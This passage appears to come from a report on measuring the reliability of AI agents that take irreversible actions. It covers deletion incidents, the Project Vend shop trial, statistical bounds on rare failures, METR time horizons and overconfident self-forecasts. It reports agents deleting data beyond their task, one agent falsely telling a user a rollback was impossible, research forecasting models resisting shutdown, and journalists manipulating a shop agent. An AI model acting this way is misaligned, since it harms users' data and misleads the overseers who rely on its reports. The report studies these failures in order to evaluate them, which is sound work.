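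### Losses that turn out to be recoverable

Agents can also be wrong about whether data can be recovered. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone for good. He tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, its false report could have made a recoverable loss permanent.

At PocketOS, the agent's text described deleting a volume as the most irreversible action possible, but Euronews describes customers' loss of access to their records and bookings as temporary. Accounts conflict on how PocketOS recovered its data and how much it recovered. Whether the deletion was irreversible therefore depended on what the host had kept and was willing to restore, which nobody could have known from the command.

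The television season appears to be the opposite case. The Swedish production company Mastiff should have been able to restore the deleted edited files from its backup system, but the backup failed and the loss became permanent. TechRadar, citing Aftonbladet, puts the loss at several hundred days of work. The raw footage survived, so editors can make the season again, but the premiere has moved from 22 November 2026 to 2027.

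These cases make it harder to label actions as reversible or irreversible in advance. A cautious operator can treat a deletion as irreversible until someone has restored a copy. Testing a restore before the agent gets access takes little effort, and it would have exposed the fault in a backup like Mastiff's if the fault already existed. After an accident, the operator should ask the host about recovery rather than rely on the agent's opinion.

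### Whether an agent deleted the season at all

Aftonbladet's sources say that Mastiff gave an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the finished episodes. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, first spoke of a technical fault and said it knew nothing about an agent. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting on its own, and that the main problem was the failed backup. Finally, TV4 said its investigation had found that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI.

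Lindqvist's denial would still hold if, for example, a person had told an agent to clear the wrong folder, because the agent would not have acted on its own. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that she did not rule out AI entirely. TV4's last statement does rule it out as the cause, but Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the channel has kept the details of its investigation private. Because the claim against the agent rests on anonymous sources and TV4's investigation is unpublished, the case should not count as a confirmed accident caused by an agent, though it is still good evidence about backups regardless of who deleted the files.

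### Why the reports do not add up to a rate

Incident databases collect such cases but do not record total agent use, which is needed to calculate an accident rate. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, describes harm to users "globally". The description is AI-generated, and the entry draws on reports by several developers. The word "globally" is not good evidence of a large number of victims, since OpenAI said it was investigating a handful of reports.

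Publicity also affects which accidents become known. A deletion that destroys a company's database makes news, while one that sets somebody back an afternoon usually doesn't. Reports from well-known victims reach more readers. Reports can also disappear. Vanlightly mentions a user's post about Google's Gemini command-line agent deleting his files, and that post no longer exists. If reports double in a year, agents may have become more dangerous, or twice as many people may be using them, or journalists may have become more interested.

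Accident reports are more useful for deciding what to test. The Replit and PocketOS cases suggest testing instructions that weren't backed by restrictions, and the Codex deletions suggest testing whether an agent confuses a temporary folder with a permanent one. An evaluator can recreate each situation in a sandbox and run an agent through it hundreds of times. This gives a failure rate over a known number of runs, but only for the tested conditions.

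### A shop with real money

Field trials avoid some of these problems, because the researchers choose the task beforehand and record everything that follows, including successes. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic staff. It lost money over about a month. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and did not accept an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15.

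Andon Labs also simulates such a business in Vending-Bench, where every run starts with the same amount of money. In the office, a bad purchase left less money for the next one. Customers also remembered how the agent had behaved, and those who had talked it into a discount could ask for another, so earlier sales affected later ones. A profit-and-loss account includes these effects and, unlike a success rate, weights each mistake by its cost.

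In a second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models, gave the agent better tools for tracking costs and added another agent as its manager. The shop did much better. Because several things changed together, the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. In a related trial at *The Wall Street Journal*, journalists persuaded the agent to give away much of its stock. The customers in that trial were different and were trying to trick the agent, so it is not a repeat of the first one.

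Each trial is a single run, however many sales it contains, so the denominator is known but is only one. A second month with the same model and customers might have ended in a profit. Nobody can repeat the month exactly, because the customers have already met the agent.

The possible losses in Project Vend were small, and Anthropic had accepted them in advance. But in 2026 several developers, including OpenAI in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, disclosed tests that affected real systems, so an evaluation can itself have irreversible effects.

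## Estimating rare failures from a limited number of runs

Even in a sandbox, where evaluators can count every run, the worst irreversible mistakes may be too rare to measure directly. An agent that sends one payment in 5,000 to the wrong account will probably not make that mistake in a few hundred test runs, and the evaluator then has to decide how much to trust a test that found no errors.

### How much a clean record is worth

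If an agent fails in a share u of its runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − u)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of u that makes this probability 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n when n is 20 or more. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. An agent with a failure rate above the limit would complete all n runs without a failure less than one time in 20.

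If an agent passes a benchmark task in all 20 runs, the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 13.9%, or about one run in seven. Its true failure rate could also be zero, and 20 runs are too few to tell the difference.

The number of runs needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below a given level depends on how many failures occur:

| Failure rate to rule out | With no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
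|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

A single failure raises the number of runs required by nearly 60%. The evaluator has to decide before the test how many failures to allow. Suppose an evaluator plans 3,000 runs, sees one failure and extends the test to 4,700, passing the agent if it doesn't fail again. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developer repairs the agent after the failure, the earlier clean runs come from a different agent and count only if the repair changed nothing else.

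Even an agent that rarely fails is likely to fail at least once if it is used enough. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 runs (1 − 0.9999^10,000) and a 95% chance in 30,000.

### Runs that count for less

The formula assumes that each run is an independent sample of the work the agent will do. Suppose an evaluator gets 3,000 clean runs by running 150 tasks 20 times each. If the agent's failures vary at random between runs, the limit on its failure rate is 0.1%. But if the agent always fails on certain tasks, like the steady agent described earlier, the repeats add no information. The sample is then 150 tasks, and the limit on the share of tasks it always fails is 2%.

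The upper limit on the failure rate also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. If a grading script misses one failure in five at random, the limit rises only from 0.1% to 0.125%. But if the script never checks whether the agent told the customer the right amount, clean runs put no upper limit on how often the agent gets that wrong, however many there are.

Rare situations cause a similar problem. If one request in 100 involves two customers with the same name, 3,000 ordinary requests will include only about 30 such cases. If the agent makes no errors, this shows only that it fails in at most about 10% of those cases. That may be enough for the company, but it gives little assurance to customers who share a name.

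### Aircraft and cars

Engineers in other fields faced this problem long before AI agents existed. As Rabanser and colleagues note, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 of them.

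Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not avoid testing on this scale. They found that models extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers remove faults still required such testing. They also considered redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 runs, and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in 100 million. But experiments had shown that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and confirming independence at such low rates would again take an impossible number of tests.

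Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem by asking what a clean record should lead people to expect. They concluded that, without other evidence, a program that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running equally long again without failing. The same reasoning applies to separate runs. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible at first, n clean runs give the next m runs this chance of all being clean:

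(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

A company that tests 1,000 payments without a mistake and then makes 1,000 real ones has about a 50% chance of at least one mistake in the real payments. To lower that chance to 5%, it would need about 19,000 test payments without a mistake. Other evidence, such as a careful development process, can justify a lower estimate. Littlewood and Strigini argued that such evidence could not come close to justifying a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

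In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires observing nearly 100 deaths.

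Testing agents is often much cheaper than testing aircraft. *Beyond pass@1* reports a cost of about half a cent per run for open models, so 30,000 runs would cost about $150. But at the $300 limit per attempt on the Erdős problems, even 3,000 runs would cost $900,000. For short tasks, an evaluator can therefore afford to test for failure rates that engineers could never test for in aircraft. Making the test resemble real use is harder, as is keeping the result relevant when the developer replaces the model a few months later.

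### What engineers add to testing

Because testing alone is not enough, safety engineers also limit the damage a failure can cause. For example, a mechanical valve that opens at a set pressure protects a boiler even if its heating software is faulty. This approach also works well for agents, because a program outside the model can enforce restrictions, such as the narrower token permissions that PocketOS lacked. Engineers can test such a program thoroughly, and sometimes prove that it works, which nobody can currently do for a large language model.

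Engineers also test dangerous situations more often than they occur in use. Kalra and Paddock recommend such accelerated testing, along with simulation and pilot studies. Suppose an agent can wrongly delete customer data only when a customer asks to close an account, which happens in one request in 100. The evaluator can then show that wrong deletions occur in fewer than one in 1,000 requests overall by showing that they occur in fewer than one in ten requests to close an account. That takes 29 runs without a wrong deletion instead of about 3,000.

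This saving depends on the evaluator being right about when deletions can happen. PocketOS's agent deleted a storage volume during unrelated work, so a test limited to requests for deletion would have missed that failure. An operator can make the small test sufficient by giving the agent the deletion tool only when a customer asks to close an account.

Other engineering methods depend on properties that agents lack. Rabanser and colleagues point out that American regulators require flight-critical software to run deterministically, and that they model thousands of possible failures in nuclear reactors. Agents can behave differently on the same input even at temperature zero. Engineers can list an agent's tools and what each could damage, but they can't list every way a model might misunderstand a request.

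Pilot studies of agents work only if somebody can accept the early failures. A company can let an agent issue 300 refunds of up to £20 to learn whether its error rate is below 1%, but the same trial with house purchases would put 300 buyers at risk.

### From short tasks to long ones

Long tasks are expensive to repeat, so evaluators would like to predict an agent's success on them from its results on shorter ones. The best-known measure for this is METR's time horizon, the task length, in human expert time, at which an agent has a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's success rate against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

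Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A success rate of 50%, or even 80%, is too low for most irreversible actions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025) found that models' 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The study had too few tasks to confidently measure horizons at very high success rates such as 95%.

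Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to fill this gap. Suppose that, for each minute of work a person would need, the agent has the same chance of failing, however far it has got. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. With a constant hazard, an agent's success rate declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and its 50% horizon h is its half-life. It completes a task of length t with probability

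2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the probability of success. For an agent with a half-life of h, the horizon for success rate s is h × log2(1/s), which gives 0.32h for 80%, about h/69 for 99% and about h/693 for 99.9%. An agent with a 12-hour half-life could do tasks of about ten minutes with 99% reliability. METR found that horizons doubled every seven months, so Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. With a doubling time of four months, the lag would be about two years.

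Ord proposed that the hazard may be constant because a long task consists of many steps, all of which have to succeed, so each extra step adds another chance of failure. He noted that this would also suggest that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### Claude Opus 4.5

In METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes from this, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

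Some of the gap may be noise. A comment on the post *How to game the METR plot* gives the 95% interval for the 50% horizon as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the lower end, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, fairly close to 27 minutes. According to METR's statement in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, the suite had too few long tasks to set a confident upper limit.

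The same statement attributes the gap to a flatter success curve. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's advantage over older ones is mainly on longer tasks. METR derives both horizons from one curve, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement of 27-minute tasks. If a new model improves only on long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at any task.

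Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 30 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 130 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 22 minutes. That is a sixth as long, whereas it would be about a third if every task had the same constant hazard. Ord recognised this possibility in a footnote.

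In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant hazard he had earlier favoured, after seeing METR's data fitted with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall during a task. The fits for all models pointed to a falling hazard, which would mean that an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next.

For irreversible actions, the choice of curve matters most at high success rates. These are the 99% horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 that follow from the published figures under each assumption:

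| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, matched to the 50% horizon | 93 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| METR's type of logistic curve, matched to both horizons | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull curve, matched to both horizons | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds |

The first estimate is about 100 times the third. In the fits that Ord discusses, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, although the two curves fit the data about equally well. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. An operator who needs 99% reliability on a ten-minute task should test the agent on ten-minute tasks instead of extrapolating from its 50% horizon.

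### Whether the risk falls during a task

The results of one run per task cannot show whether hazards fall during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as falling hazards. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* and proposes a way to use repeated runs instead. If the hazard is constant and a long task is simply more of the same work, passing a task twice is as hard as passing a task of double the length once. The longer task is harder than the two passes if the hazard rises during a task, and easier if it falls.

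Zhao applied this test to METR's two public releases of individual run records. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, the data suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to avoid shared technical faults. The results were weaker in the newer release. Only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test across batches showed a rise. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that people had been timed on, none of ten models showed one.

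These results rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, including that tasks of different lengths have the same spread of difficulty. A rising hazard may also mean only that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. Researchers would have to test agents on several lengths of the same task to find out whether this explains the rise. The repeated runs undermine the claim that agents become safer as they go on, but they do not establish that agents become less safe.

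Zhao also reports that when Moss allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, estimates of the 80% horizon differed by about a factor of ten depending on whether they described a typical task or the average over all tasks. Someone delegating a single task needs to know which one a published horizon describes.

### Measured success on longer tasks

*Beyond pass@1* measured the effect of length on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Ten open models ran each task three times with a standard scaffold. Their average pass@1 fell and then levelled off:

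| Time a person would need | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

The paper concludes that reliability falls faster than independent errors at each step would predict, but its prediction is based on the longer tasks being only four times as long as the shortest ones. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks and 22.2% of those between 30 and 120 minutes, compared with a predicted 33%. By human time, the longer tasks were at least six times as long as any of the shortest. At six times the length, the prediction falls to 19%, slightly below the model's actual success rate.

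Across the full range of task lengths, success fell much more slowly than a constant hazard per human minute would imply. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of the shortest tasks and 79.8% of tasks of two hours or more. With a constant hazard, its success rate on those longer tasks would have been at most 17%.

The time a task takes a person is probably a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. The average score for partly completed work fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. An operator who extrapolated from document tasks to software would greatly underestimate the decline.

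Longer tasks also seem to be harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first part in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. The paper interprets this as evidence that one error leads to another, but a more difficult first part is a simpler explanation, because errors that build up over a long task would mostly appear later.

The ranking of models also changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but came fourth on the longest, at 66.7%. A company that chose it based on short tests would have passed over three models that did better on long tasks.

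Counting an agent's steps instead of human minutes might give better forecasts, but success also depends on more than the number of steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success rates fell as the number of steps grew on every task that was not trivial for the model, and that the rate of decline depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model. According to the paper, a pass at a benchmark's usual length gives almost no information about a run 20 steps longer. Some caution is reasonable, because if each step succeeds 97% of the time and any failure ends the task, an agent completes 78% of eight-step tasks but 38% of 32-step tasks.

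### Tasks that forgive mistakes

METR's tasks differ from irreversible work in that very few of them punish a single mistake. METR includes this, under the term "unpunishing", in its own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*.

METR's scores count a repaired mistake as a success, which can make time horizons too optimistic for irreversible work. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 40% of runs on some task and repairs three quarters of those mistakes before it finishes. It succeeds in 90% of runs, but would succeed in only 60% if the mistakes could not be undone. METR's scores do not measure how large this difference would be for a given model.

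Kwa and colleagues scored all but the shortest tasks on 16 "messiness" factors that tend to make real work harder than a test, including whether the agent can make an irreversible mistake and whether the environment is hard to reset. A task gets one point for each factor that applies. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length, but over time they improved at about the same pace on both. These findings are based on the total messiness score, and a task can score four points without an irreversible step, so they do not show how much irreversibility alone lowers success. The findings are also weak evidence about very messy work, because the suite contained none.

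The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks that agents can complete. According to Naam, the 80% horizon for work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than these extrapolations implied. Real research differs from METR's tasks in many ways, including unclear goals and results that a program can't grade, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from mistakes that agents can't undo. The gap is still a reason for a company not to apply a benchmark horizon directly to its own work.

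### From a thousand requests to a million

A developer may want to know whether a failure that never appeared in 1,000 test requests will appear in a million real ones. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 failures per 1,000 requests, or 3,000 in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to make a more precise forecast by measuring how close each test request came to causing a failure.

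A model that answers a request safely may still have a small probability of answering it harmfully. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. They estimate it for each request, either from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a harmful answer or by generating many answers and counting. They then extrapolate from the requests with the highest probabilities.

The extrapolation relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For an elicitation probability p, they calculate the score

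−log(−log p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, in which the highest score to expect among n requests rises linearly with the logarithm of n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

In an invented example, the most dangerous request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million, or 10^−8, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests:

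| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 340 |

A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 test requests could still predict that a million requests would include some with a real chance of causing a failure.

To forecast the chance of at least one failure, Jones and colleagues combine the risks of all requests. If request i has elicitation probability p_i, and the model answers each request once, the chance is

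1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

This can be high even if every individual probability is low.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of Jones and colleagues' experiments tested whether Claude models from 2024 would reveal how to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, but their average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

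An error of a factor of 50 is large, but the probabilities ranged over many orders of magnitude. The direction of the errors also matters for safety, and the extreme-value method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, based on 1,000 test requests, were off by a factor of about 20.

The method did better in a smaller experiment that generated whole answers instead of calculating the probability of one particular sentence. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases they were right about whether any request would produce harmful information more than half the time.

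Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions, such as a model resisting being shut down. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts and multiple-choice questions with two possible actions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the wrong choice were off by an average of five percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answer to such a question may not match what an agent does when it has real tools.

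All these forecasts assume that the test requests and the real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, for example because attackers adapt or people give a better model harder work. The method also depends on only ten test requests, so one unusual request can change the forecast, and a small test may contain none of the most dangerous kind. The researchers checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test.

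Applying the method to agents would cost more. An agent's failure usually depends on a series of tool calls and their results, so an evaluator cannot calculate the probability of failure from one answer. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would take 100,000 runs, and most tasks with a failure rate well below 1 in 100 would still show no failures.

One possible shortcut is to stop recorded sessions just before a commit step and measure how likely the model is to make the harmful call. OpenAI's simulated deployment already continues real sessions from a fixed point. An evaluator could then extrapolate from the sessions in which the harmful call was most likely, as Jones and colleagues do. The forecast would miss failures that begin earlier, such as looking up the wrong customer, unless the recorded sessions included those mistakes.

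## How to score a single attempt

An operator who lets an agent act once needs to know what the attempt is worth on average, including the harm if it fails. Pass@1 leaves out the harm, and it counts a task the agent declined the same as a task the agent ruined. An evaluator can correct both faults by deciding before the test which actions are final, how heavily to penalize each kind of failure, and what score to give the agent for declining. During the test, the agent gets one run at each of many new tasks and states its chance of success before it acts. The evaluator then reports the average value of an attempt and an upper limit on the rate of severe failures.

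### Grading the failures

The evaluator first marks which of the agent's tools change the outside state, as Liu and colleagues did. A script can then find every commit step in the record of a run.

Each kind of failure then needs a grade. OpenAI graded severity in *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of office work from 44 occupations in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's. OpenAI took work by GPT-5 that had lost this comparison and asked other experts to grade it:

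| Grade | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer | About 3% |
| Bad | Unfit for use, but not offensive or dangerous | About 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, though the professional's work was better | About 48% |
| Model better | The second expert disagreed that GPT-5 had lost | About 23% |

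Nearly half of these failures would have done little harm, so a plain count of failures exaggerates the damage. The last row shows that experts often disagree about which piece of work is better. The grades may therefore be unreliable, and an evaluator should have more than one person grade each serious failure.

GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and less than 2% of its work was catastrophic. Even that rate could cancel the saving from using the model. By *GDPval*'s figures, an expert who tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and redoes the task if necessary saves about $54 on a task that would otherwise cost $361. *GDPval* acknowledges that this estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If reviewers missed one catastrophic result in ten, the saving would disappear if each missed result cost about $30,000 on average.

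*GDPval* grades documents that nobody has yet used, so it has no grade for reversibility. An agent's failures need one, because a refund to the wrong customer is less serious if the bank can recall it the same day. Rabanser and colleagues' three-step severity scale covers agents' actions, but it is too narrow to compare booking the wrong seat with losing a database.

### New tasks before repeated runs

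An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks and more runs of each task. Let B be the variance of the agent's success probability between tasks, and W the average variance between runs of the same task. If the evaluator draws T tasks at random and runs each K times, the variance of the average score is

B/T + W/(TK)

The formula follows from elementary probability. The average of K runs on a task varies around the task's true success probability with variance W/K, and that probability varies around the overall average with variance B. Averaging over T independent tasks divides both variances by T, which gives B/T + W/(TK). For a fixed total of TK runs, W/(TK) stays the same however the evaluator divides them, while B/T shrinks only when there are more tasks.

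The published results for Claude Opus 5 on the 507 business tasks described earlier imply a B of about 0.18 and a W of about 0.04. With these values, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in pass@1, would be as follows:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 507 | 1 | 507 | 2.1 points |
| 507 | 20 | 10,140 | 1.9 points |
| 2,028 | 5 | 10,140 | 1.0 point |
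| 10,140 | 1 | 10,140 | 0.5 points |

Running every task nineteen more times reduces the error by only 0.2 points, whereas using the same number of runs on new tasks would reduce it by about three quarters.

New tasks cost more than repeats, however, because somebody has to write them and check the answers. If writing a task costs a and one run costs b, the best number of runs per task is the square root of (a/b) × (W/B). For Opus 5 on these tasks, that gives about five runs if a task costs 100 times as much as a run, and one if the costs are equal. Evaluators also need repeats to find out whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time, as does a company that will give its agent the same task every day.

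The tasks must resemble the work the agent will do. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed *GDPval* and two similar benchmarks and found their tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. An agent could score well on thousands of such tasks and still do badly when users give it vague requests.

### A forecast before the commit step

The agent should state its chance of success after it has looked things up but before it takes the irreversible step, while an operator can still stop it. The evaluator then measures the forecasts' calibration (how well they match the success rate) and discrimination (for which 0.5 is chance level), both described earlier.

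To score a forecast c, the evaluator can use the Brier rule, which awards 1 − (c − y)², where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the true probability is p, the expected award is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

This is highest when c equals p, so an agent cannot improve its award by exaggerating or by feigning doubt.

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that models could learn to predict fairly well which questions they could answer, but that their calibration was worse on new kinds of task. However, answering a question changes nothing in the world, and a long task can go wrong in more ways.

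In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident. Most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance, but more capable models were not generally better at this, except within the Claude family.

The researchers then added a penalty for failure. A model received nine offers of work in a row and could accept or decline each. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. They chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every offer or declining every offer would earn nothing on average. A model that accepted only the tasks it could do would average 50 cents per offer.

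Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before, and its profits stayed close to zero. Sonnet's discrimination had not improved, so its gains came from being more selective. All the models chose roughly as a rational agent would if its forecasts were true. Their mistakes came mainly from inflated forecasts, which suggests that telling an agent the penalty for failure will not by itself make it careful enough.

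Experience within a task helped models' forecasts less than Barkan and colleagues had expected. On longer software tasks, they asked ten models for a new forecast after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the rest.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found even larger errors on 100 harder software tasks. For each model, one copy did the task and another estimated the chance of success, either beforehand with read-only access to the code or afterwards with the finished change in view:

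| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Each model told successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, even though it had less information beforehand. None of the differences is statistically significant by itself. Kaddour and colleagues suggest an explanation, which is that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. The result is mildly encouraging for irreversible tasks, because there is no sign that asking early makes the forecasts worse.

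Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts, which reduced the average gap between forecast and success rate to 0.01. But the correction does not change the order of the forecasts, so discrimination stayed at 0.58.

Training may improve both calibration and discrimination. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small open model for forecasts that matched the outcome of its attempt. In a simulated household, the average calibration gap fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Discrimination in the first few steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the version of the reward. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that training a model to judge itself may change the ability it is judging, but Hathidara's agent completed as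 many tasks as before.

The trained agent mostly learned to predict which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, so forecasts like these would help an operator with the steady agent described earlier but not with the erratic one.

Hathidara also found that in two of three environments, step number and output length alone predicted success about as well as a trained forecast, or better. Evaluators should therefore compare forecasts made at the same stage of a task. Otherwise, an agent may seem good at forecasting only because it reports more confidence near the end. All three experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so operators have to repeat the measurement on the agent they intend to use.

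### Risk and coverage

*GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes two ways to avoid a bad attempt. The agent can decline the task, which is abstention, or the operator can withhold any task whose forecast falls below a threshold, which *GLiDE* calls deferral. The operator can change the threshold without retraining the agent. Both methods produce a figure for coverage, which is the share of tasks the agent takes on, and one for risk, which is the share of those tasks that it fails.

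Suppose an evaluator gives two agents the same 200 tasks. Agent A acts on all of them and succeeds on 188. Agent B acts on 150, succeeds on 148 and declines the other 50. A leads on pass@1, 94% to 74%. A has 100% coverage and 6% risk, while B has 75% coverage and 1.3% risk.

These figures alone do not show whether B is a better judge of its own ability or merely more cautious. To find out, the evaluator can sort A's results by its forecasts and see what would have happened at different thresholds:

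| Lowest forecast accepted | Tasks A takes on | Failures | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 12 | 100% | 6.0% |
| 80% | 180 | 7 | 90% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 150 | 4 | 75% | 2.7% |
| 97% | 100 | 1 | 50% | 1.0% |

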